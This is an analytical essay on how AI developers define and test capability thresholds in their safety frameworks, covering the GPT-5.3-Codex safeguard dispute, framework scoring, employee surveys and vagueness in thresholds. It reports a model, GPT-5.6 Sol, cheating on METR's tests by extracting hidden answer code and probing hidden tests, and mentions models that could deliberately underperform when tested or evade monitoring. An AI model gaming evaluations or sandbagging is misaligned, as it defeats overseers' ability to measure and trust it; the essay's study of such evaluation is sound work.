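Choosing one reading removed the ambiguity, but the definition is still quite vague. Version 3.1 requires it to be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, and Anthropic does not say how to measure aggregate capabilities. Two careful people could accept the definition, look at the same year of progress, and still disagree about whether the threshold had been met.

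### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An ambiguity in OpenAI's framework caused more trouble because it came to light when the company had a model to release. The safeguards the framework requires for a model at the High level in cyber include protection against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions. This requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment" and contains no further condition.

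In a neighbouring column on the risks that the safeguards address, OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A model that could get round OpenAI's restrictions and monitoring might, "in conjunction with" that ability, leave the company unable to track other risks.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" that the wording of its safety framework was ambiguous. Readers could take it to require misalignment safeguards for every model at the High cybersecurity level. OpenAI meant to require them only for models that also have long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

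OpenAI was already monitoring internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded in the same document that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. So OpenAI had apparently missed a requirement of its own framework if the rule covered every High cyber model, but not if the rule covered only autonomous ones.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments and therefore SB 53, a California law that took effect in January and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this interpretation and said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous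 to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account for the Midas Project, adds that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

The text supports the critics' reading. The other safeguards in the same list apply to High cyber models whether or not they are autonomous, and nothing marks this one as an exception. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it might respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a misalignment report if the model is High in *any* category, including biology. If the cyber rule applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that requirement.

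The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The list of safeguards is headed "risk-specific", which suggests that each safeguard matches a risk beside it, and the only risk there that a misalignment safeguard would obviously address is the one involving long-range autonomy. So OpenAI may well have meant what it now says it meant, but this does not show that the published rule required nothing more.

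OpenAI's interpretation also made the rule harder to check. On the critics' reading, the safeguards were required because OpenAI had already decided to treat the model as High. On OpenAI's reading, someone also had to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. After the Hugging Face incident, in which the models reportedly worked on their own for days, Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, which would mean the safeguards were required on either reading.

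Anthropic had found ambiguities in its own policy in 2024, after a year of using it. They concerned the interval between evaluations and whether the company could replace some placeholder tests without amending the policy. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced the tests without an amendment. It listed both among the cases where it fell short of the letter of its policy, whereas OpenAI treated the ambiguity as a reason why it had not fallen short. However, Anthropic's three-day delay was much easier to admit than a breach would have been for OpenAI.

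### When vagueness is a good objection

An unclear word does not always spoil an argument. A recipe can call for a pinch of salt, but a prescription cannot call for a pinch of morphine. Walton has a scheme for objections of this sort, which he calls argument from the vagueness of a verbal classification. Slightly simplified, it runs:

- The argument belongs to a discussion that requires a certain level of precision.
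- The argument relies on a property whose definition is too vague for that level.
- So the argument is deficient, and people ought to reject it.

The critical questions are whether the discussion needs the precision the objector demands, whether the definition falls short of it, and why the vagueness is a problem in this case. Showing only that a term is vague is therefore a weak objection, since nearly every word in ordinary use is somewhat vague.

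A model that cannot answer undergraduate biology questions falls below the "significantly help" threshold wherever one draws the line, so the objection that the term is vague fails in that case. When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, it believed that even its best models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, vague thresholds were doing little harm at the time. The objection gets stronger as models approach the threshold, because their classification then starts to depend on exactly where the line is.

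The need for precision also grows when outsiders rely on the definition. Engineers who use a threshold to plan next year's security work can manage with a rough description, and they can ask its author what it means. A state official deciding whether a company broke its framework needs a more precise definition. SB 53 raised the level of precision required, even for definitions whose wording stayed the same.

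Ambiguity in a threshold definition is harmless as long as every reasonable reading leads to the same classification. The GPT-5.3-Codex wording did not meet this condition, because one reading required safeguards that the other did not.

A successful objection defeats the developer's argument that a model is below the level, but it does not show that the model is above it.

### Twelve frameworks compared

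Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked at how much the frameworks actually commit companies to do. They examined the twelve that companies had published after a summit in Seoul in 2024 and scored each against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings of equal weight:

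- identifying risks
- analysing and evaluating them, which includes setting thresholds
- treating them with safeguards
- governing the whole process

A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention it and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

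The median company scored 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
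| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling of 54% suggests that companies could make much firmer commitments by adopting ones that at least one competitor has already made. The ceiling is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, so companies have fewer good examples to copy when they write thresholds.

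Several of the findings concern vague language. Most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Many promised to develop safeguards without specifying them. All twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. OpenAI, for example, puts figures on severe harm but not on the probability of it that it would accept. It promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

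Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

There are reasons to treat the percentages with some caution. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the co-authors, and the co-authors describe it as an aspiration rather than current practice. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The exact scores depend on judgement and on how much weight is given to wording. Google DeepMind scored a point below Meta, partly because its framework relied more on discretionary phrases. Another assessment, which considered a wider range of evidence, gave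 Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The study measured only whether a commitment was present, so a company could score well with a clear threshold that was far too high.

The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and several companies have since published fuller frameworks. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

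### The costs of precision

Putting a number on every threshold would remove much of the vagueness, but it can still be unclear which models a threshold covers. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures dishonesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

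A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. A developer whose model scores 52% has a strong incentive to keep adjusting it until the score drops by a few points, and training a model to do well on MASK may be easier than making it honest. The 49% score alone does not show that xAI gamed the test. There is little reason, though, to think that a model at 49% is much safer than one at 51%. Walton's companion scheme for this complaint, argument from the arbitrariness of a verbal classification, applies when a discussion requires a reason for drawing the line in one place rather than another.

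Numerical thresholds also go out of date. An early draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. Tests change too. In July 2025, OpenAI overhauled a set of hacking challenges it used to measure cyber skills, partly to remove tasks that had become trivial, so the same pass mark would have meant something different on the new set.

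Even a numerical threshold can lack the detail it appears to provide. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on the capabilities of very advanced AI, based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. The values also do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI published for its own models because they come from its internal code.

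OpenAI's existing framework combines levels described in words with test scores that serve as warning signs. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI regarded high scores on three cyber tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High level. Anthropic relies even more on argument, and acknowledges in version 3.1 of its framework that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

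These drawbacks are a fair defence of some vagueness, but a much weaker defence of ambiguity and underspecification, which a company can often fix without choosing a number. Anthropic clarified what it meant by double the rate of progress with a revised paragraph and a footnote, five weeks after publishing the original. OpenAI could specify who the attacker is in its cyber threshold, or add a clause saying that its misalignment rule applies only to models with long-range autonomy. In February 2026 it promised to make the second point explicit in a future version of the framework, but it doesn't appear to have released a new version since.

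## Evidence that a model falls below a threshold

Even when everyone agrees on what a threshold means, the developer has to show that its model lacks the ability in question. This evidence premise is hard to support because nobody can observe a lack of ability directly. Testers can watch a model break into a server, but if the attempt fails, they have to argue that it failed because the model is not capable enough.

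### The inability argument

Developers have mostly relied on inability arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version in which a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer divides this claim into several capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the system has not crossed any of them. This argument does not rely on safeguards, whereas a control argument relies on them to stop a model that could otherwise do harm. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model to behave well even though it could do harm.

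Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. A developer following their template would take three steps:

1. Describe the ways in which the model could lead to harm. Each description names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical person with no security expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would. The developer begins with the easiest routes to harm, on the reasoning that a model that fails at these is unlikely to manage harder ones.
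2. Choose stand-in tasks for the model to attempt. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The developer sets a pass mark by estimating how well people at each skill level would do without the model.
3. Run the tests. If the scores stay below the pass mark, the developer infers that the model cannot give the attacker this much help.

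Each step in the template comes with the further claims it depends on. The list of routes has to cover the ones that matter, results on the challenges have to predict performance against real infrastructure, and the testers have to draw out everything the model can do. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons the evidence might fail to support a claim. For example, testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to do badly, and skills that look harmless on separate tests might be dangerous in combination.

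The template treats each claim as either true or false, and its creators suggest that later versions attach probabilities. The chance that every claim is true falls quickly as an argument gets longer. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That does not mean the model has a 40% chance of being dangerous, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness contains a false claim.

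The template also limits the inability argument to familiar kinds of attack, because a developer can't design a test for a kind that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, it relies instead on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on the practice of safety engineers, who have written safety cases since the British nuclear industry introduced them in 1965. They keep a safety case up to date from the start of a system's development until its decommissioning. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for the decision to deploy, so it starts late by this standard, though they expect the developer to revise the case when new threats appear.

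### Thirty failures in a row

A model that completes a task without cheating can do it, but a model that fails once may still be able to, so testers repeat their tests. Anthropic ran each of its tests of AI-research ability 30 times on Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026.

Suppose a model fails a task 30 times out of 30. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^30. The highest success rate at which such a run would still happen at least one time in 20 is the solution of

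(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

With 95% confidence, zero successes in 30 attempts rule out only success rates above about 9.5%. After *n* failures in a row, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, which here gives 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 consecutive failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

A 9.5% success rate could be very useful to an attacker who can keep trying, can tell when an attempt has worked, and loses little when one fails. Such an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. The same rate would be much less useful if each attempt took months of laboratory work or risked arrest. It would be nearly useless for replacing a company's researchers, because the model would do the job properly only about one time in ten. Failures are therefore better evidence against abilities that must be reliable, like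 those in the AI-research thresholds, than against abilities that need to work only once to cause a disaster.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but 30 attempts at one task usually share the same instructions and tools. If the tools are faulty, they may spoil all 30 attempts, and the testers then learn little more than they would from one.

### What more attempts cannot fix

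Testing a model with weak tools can hide much of what it can do. In one test, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of low-level machine-learning code. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. With Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), the model made the code at most 190 times faster, just short of the 8-hour level. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427 times, past the 40-hour level.

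Goemans and colleagues propose that, in the most demanding cases, testers keep improving the model's instructions and tools, and train it further on the relevant kind of task, until the gains tail off. A government might still get more out of the model, for example by using its own secret collection of software flaws. They therefore suggest setting the pass mark low enough that a model that does somewhat better in real use than in the tests would still not be dangerous.

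The stand-in tasks may also be faulty. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, summarises a model's ability in software work as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. When METR examined the failures of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the model did not have. Excluding them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

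Tasks that work as intended can still be unrepresentative, so their results can overstate or understate what a model can do. METR has generally found that AI agents do better on software tests than in messier settings. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. If this pattern holds, a model that fails the tests would probably do even worse outside them. This is less reassuring about misuse, because a human attacker can supply the common sense that the model lacks.

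A model might also recognise that it is taking a test and underperform on purpose, which repeating the test would not reveal.

### When a model passes the easy tests

Failing a test can rule out that a model has reached a threshold only if any model at the threshold would almost certainly pass. Such a test has to be fairly easy, so a model well short of the threshold may pass it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model at the threshold has a 99% chance of passing and a strong model short of it has a 90% chance. A tester who began with even odds between the two would put the chance that the model is at the threshold at about 9% after a failure and 52% after a pass. After a pass, the tester can no longer use the test as evidence that the model is below the threshold, and has gained almost no evidence that the model has reached it.

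Anthropic's tests for its old threshold on entry-level research work reached this point in late 2025. One set consisted of small research projects, many of them cut-down versions of work by the company's staff. A score below 0.6 ruled out that a model had reached the threshold, while a higher score meant the model needed closer scrutiny. Anthropic reported a score of 0.604 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The table shows how Opus 4.5 and two later models did on this set and three other tests, with the mark Anthropic set for each test.

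| Test | Mark | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research projects (average score) | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× | 52× |
| Forecasting error, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Writing a compiler (complex checks passed) | 90% | 69% | 66% | 77% |

Testers call a test saturated when models do so well on it that the results are no longer useful. Anthropic concluded from the Mythos Preview results that the tests as a group no longer provided evidence that its models were below the threshold.

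Opus 4.6 still missed some of the marks. The company could have based its case on one of these, such as the compiler, but it didn't. That seems right, because passing 90% of the complex checks represents about 40 hours of expert work on an unfamiliar programming language, and some good junior researchers would presumably fall short of that. Failing a test that a competent researcher might also fail doesn't show that a model can't do a researcher's job.

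### Asking the staff

Anthropic had nearly exhausted its automated tests, so it also surveyed employees about Opus 4.5. It recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, and each spent more than two hours judging how well the model could do their work. Anthropic would count the survey as evidence that the model was below the threshold if fewer than half the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job, and if their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold.

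None of the 18 respondents thought the model had reached the threshold, and their median estimate was a 100% increase in productivity (2x), so the result met both conditions. But the conditions were very lenient. The survey would still have counted as evidence that the model could not replace a junior researcher if eight of the 18 had said it already could. The mean estimate was a 220% increase (3.2x), so a rule based on the mean would have given the opposite answer.

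For Opus 4.6, the survey became the main evidence behind Anthropic's decision that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic asked 16 employees, this time including people who were not heavy users, whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and found that they had either been thinking of a different or easier standard or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

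The reason for the follow-up was that several of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as expecting the model to replace a researcher while doubting that it could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But questioning only the people who gave worrying answers can only lower the number of worrying answers.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further problems with the survey. The most pessimistic answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. The survey began by telling employees that their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered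 the question after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 employees who put the chance below 50% and one unclear answer.

The sample is also small. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had answered "no", the same calculation as before would still allow about 17% of the staff to think "yes". A larger sample would not help if employees are bad judges of the question, and METR doubts that they are good judges, based on its own trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity.

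METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own measurements and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated much of a dangerous field of science. Those months of use are good evidence, but a developer can't have such evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

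The survey on Mythos Preview was less favourable. One of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it did not.

By then the threshold had also changed, to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers or doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below it mainly because of the company's daily experience of working with the model. The company published examples of the model's mistakes, including one in which the model mistook the target figure for a training run's progress so far and announced that the run had finished. Anthropic still gave similar grounds in its system card for Mythos 5.1, judging that model to be well below the company's human researchers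 and engineers.

Experience of this sort has an advantage over the automated tests because it comes from the actual job. For instance, Anthropic found many everyday research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found easy. However, outsiders cannot check such experience. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the judgement on Mythos Preview after talking to employees and watching their work, and the company admits that the basis for that judgement is "inherently difficult" to make legible.

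### How to score a model that cheats

A model can also get a good score by cheating, and testers have to decide how to interpret the score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

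METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

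A choice like this can decide whether a model falls above or below a threshold. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered a 20-hour horizon still below the level at which a model could pose catastrophic risks by automating AI research or surviving outside human control. If a developer treated 20 hours as a threshold, Sol would fall below it when cheating counts as failure and above it under either of the other methods. Even the standard method would leave Sol's classification uncertain, because its interval extends to 40 hours.

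Theways METR scored cheating made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to just 3 hours 50 minutes when cheating counted as success. Anyone who wants to show that a model is below a threshold could check whether it stays below when cheating is scored as generously as possible. Under that scoring, Codex-Max stays below a 20-hour threshold, but Sol does not.

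Each of the three methods has a drawback. A run in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Treating the run as missing avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Long tasks were already scarce, since only five of the 228 tasks in the collection are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

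How best to score cheating also depends on the threshold. If the threshold concerns whether a model could replace a researcher, it is reasonable to score a stolen answer as a failure, because the model has not done the research. But if it concerns whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, the theft itself is evidence that it can. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so a small change to a prompt might change the measured time horizon.

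METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This inference is sensible but weaker than one based on a robust measurement, because a new model could depart from the trend.

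## Borderline models and the burden of proof

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. Such a model is hard to place on either side of a threshold because nobody knows how capable it is. Another model could be just as hard to place even if testers knew exactly what it could do, because the threshold's wording does not settle whether the model crosses it. Both are borderline models, but more testing can help only with a model like Sol.

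### Missing facts and unsettled definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A boy may be a relative borderline case of obesity because people cannot tell whether he is obese by looking at him, but his mother can find out by calculating his body mass index. A case is absolute if no method of inquiry could settle it. For example, if someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, examining the body will not show whether this was a decapitation.

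Suppose a threshold covers models that "significantly help" novices to make a weapon, and testers measure help by how many more novices in every 10,000 would succeed with the model than without it. A model that adds no successes is clearly below the threshold, and one that adds 1,000 (an invented figure) is clearly above it.

Early tests might show only that a model adds between 0 and 1,000 successes. This is a relative borderline case, because a larger trial might narrow the range to between 0 and 5, which would put the model below the threshold. Suppose instead that a perfect trial finds that another model adds exactly 60. Reasonable people could disagree about whether 60 is significant, and a second perfect trial wouldn't settle the disagreement because it would find 60 again.

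A developer can tell which problem it has by imagining that every test had returned an exact and correct result. If the developer still could not classify the model, it needs to clarify the definition. Many real models probably have both problems. For example, a trial might narrow the range to between 30 and 90 successes, after which further trials would not help.

A developer that gets the diagnosis wrong could keep commissioning tests for a question that no test can answer. It could also blame the definition too early, which is tempting because testing is expensive. The encyclopedia's example is the question of where a snake's tail begins. It sounds unanswerable, but the tail begins where the rib cage ends.

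The developer could instead stipulate a cut-off, for instance by counting help as significant if it produces at least 70 extra successes. The ordinary meaning of "significant" does not include a cut-off at 70, so this would be a new rule rather than a choice between two readings of an ambiguous phrase. People can judge the rule by how simple and useful it is, and by whether it classifies the clear cases as before. But if a company picks 70 in the week its model scores 60, that does not show that the model was below the threshold before the rule was made.

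### A thousand checkpoints

Vague thresholds are open to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. It appears to follow that a million grains do not make a heap either.

A training run can produce the same puzzle. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as its training goes on. Suppose that a developer has checkpoints numbered from 0 to 1,000, and that each one helps one more novice in 10,000 than the checkpoint before it. Checkpoint 60 therefore adds 60 successes. The argument runs:

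- Checkpoint 0 is below the level.
- If checkpoint 0 is below the level, so is checkpoint 1.
- If checkpoint 1 is below the level, so is checkpoint 2.
- The same holds for every later pair, up to checkpoints 999 and 1,000.
- So checkpoint 1,000 is below the level.

The conclusion is false, but each step looks plausible because one extra success in 10,000 hardly seems enough to turn insignificant help into significant help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), an argument of this kind needs a series of values along the dimension that determines whether a word applies. Neighbouring values must barely differ, and the word must be true of the first value and false of the last. The checkpoints meet these conditions. A cautious regulator could also run the argument backwards, starting from the fact that checkpoint 1,000 is above the level, and wrongly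 conclude that checkpoint 0 is too.

A company could make this mistake by comparing each new model only with its immediate predecessor. Anthropic avoided it in version 2.2 of its policy by comparing each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. If every model had 1.2 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step would look important. But the eighth model after the last assessed one would have 1.2^8, or about 4.3, times its effective compute, which is past the fourfold increase that called for a new assessment. The rule made the company look again before small steps had added up to a large one, though it did not reveal where the threshold lay.

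Most philosophers think that one of the steps in a sorites argument must be faulty, but they disagree about how. Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On their view, some checkpoint is the last one below the level, so "this checkpoint is below the level" is either true or false of every checkpoint, including number 60. Near the boundary, nobody can know which, and a developer that classifies a close case correctly has been lucky. To know that checkpoint 60 is below the level, a developer would need a margin for error, so checkpoint 61 would have to be below it as well.

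Supervaluationists think that ordinary usage leaves the boundary undecided. They count a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Suppose that the acceptable cut-offs for "significant" run from 20 extra successes to 200. "This checkpoint is below the level" is then true of checkpoint 10, false of checkpoint 500, and neither true nor false of checkpoint 60. Supervaluationists still accept that some checkpoint is the last one below the level, since every acceptable cut-off produces one. But on their view it is not true of any particular checkpoint that it is the last, which many critics find hard to accept.

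A developer does not have to choose between these theories. They differ on whether "checkpoint 60 is below the level" has a truth value, but under either theory, no one is entitled to assert it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an owner who concedes that a ferry is borderline seaworthy is not free to believe that it is seaworthy. Similarly, a developer that concedes that its model is borderline has given up the evidence premise and can no longer use the below-threshold argument.

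### The blurred edge of "cannot be ruled out"

One natural repair is to add a middle category for models that a developer cannot rule out as having crossed the threshold, but the edges of that category are vague too. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when it begins. Similarly, if acceptable cut-offs for "significant" start at 20 extra successes, someone can ask why they don't start at 19. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Some deny that it exists or consider it incoherent, but Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that recent critics have confused it with a different kind of borderline borderline case.

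"Cannot be ruled out" also leaves the standard of evidence unclear. Taken literally, it applies to nearly every model, because a developer can almost never reduce the chance of a hidden ability to zero. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic predicted that for a substantial period it might be unable to rule out the risk "to our satisfaction", even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. (It has since called such a period a "zone of ambiguity".) The footnote does not specify how much evidence would satisfy the company.

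A middle category can still be useful because it moves the blurred line to where mistakes do less harm. A developer that wrongly puts a clearly safe model in the middle category applies some unnecessary safeguards. Without that category, a mistake near the line could leave a dangerous model on the lighter tier.

### Choosing safeguards before settling the label

A developer can often decide which safeguards to use without deciding which side of the threshold its model is on. Suppose that stronger safeguards cost 2 units, and that they avert an expected loss of 50 units if the model is above the line and nothing if it is below. If *p* is the probability that the model is above, the safeguards are worth applying when

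50*p* > 2

*p* > 2/50 = 4%

If a model has a 10% chance of being above the line, the safeguards avert an expected loss of 0.10 × 50 = 5 units and impose a loss of 2 units. The developer should therefore apply them even though it thinks the model is 90% likely to be below the line.

The general rule is to apply the safeguards when *p* exceeds their cost divided by the loss they would avert. Changing either figure can change this cutoff a great deal.

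| Cost of the safeguards | Loss averted if the model is above | Apply them if the chance of "above" exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 4% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 50 | 20% |
| 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 60 | 50 | Never |

The second column is the loss that the safeguards avert, which may be much smaller than the total loss. Weaker safeguards avert less, so justifying them takes stronger evidence of danger. For example, if misuse of a model would cause a loss of 50 units but the filters prevent only a tenth of it, the right figure is 5, and the filters are worth using only if the chance of "above" is at least 40%.

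The same calculation gives the value of further testing. For the model with a 10% chance of being above the threshold, applying the safeguards straight away costs 2 units. With a perfect test, the developer would need them only one time in ten, for an average cost of 0.2 units. The test is therefore worth 1.8 units, provided that the developer keeps the safeguards on until the result comes in. It is worth nothing if the facts are already known and only the definition is unclear.

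In that second situation the developer can leave out the label. It knows that checkpoint 60 adds 60 successes per 10,000, so it can compare the expected loss from those successes with the loss that safeguards would impose. Suppose that the safeguards avert 0.05 units of expected loss for each extra success per 10,000 and impose a loss of 2 units themselves. They avert 50 units for checkpoint 1,000 and 3 units for checkpoint 60, so they are worth having for both. The break-even point is checkpoint 40. This is a sharp line in the middle of the blurred region, but it comes from comparing losses and doesn't depend on what "significant" means. Errors close to the line do little harm, since the safeguards for checkpoint 39 would impose only 0.05 units more loss than they averted.

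The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry describes a probabilistic model of the word "tall" in which the cut-off is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 175 cm then has about a 16% chance of counting as tall. A similar curve for "significant help" could predict what percentage of people would call checkpoint 60's help significant. Multiplying that percentage by 50 units would be a mistake, because checkpoint 60 is equally dangerous whatever people call it.

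### Where the numbers would come from

The cost of safeguards is the easiest figure to estimate. It includes staff, computing power, delays, and the value of legitimate work that filters block. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees working on security or closely related tasks to meet the ASL-3 security standard.

The loss averted is much harder to estimate, because it is the product of several uncertain numbers. Suppose an attack would do $200 billion of damage, an unprotected model above the line would raise the yearly probability of an attack by one percentage point, and the safeguards would remove half of that increase. They would then avert an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If they cost $40 million a year, the break-even probability is again 4%. But if the model would add only a tenth of a percentage point, the break-even probability rises to 40%. Historical records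 of attacks, expert forecasts and trials of the safeguards can all help estimate these numbers, but no one can measure how much a model adds to the probability of an attack that has never happened.

Developers have to estimate the chance that the model is above the threshold from test results and expert judgement, both of which have weaknesses. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also required forecasts of how much the model's test results would improve before the next comprehensive assessment, given further training and better techniques for drawing out its abilities. Anthropic described these forecasts as informal and hoped to make them reliable enough for judgements about risk.

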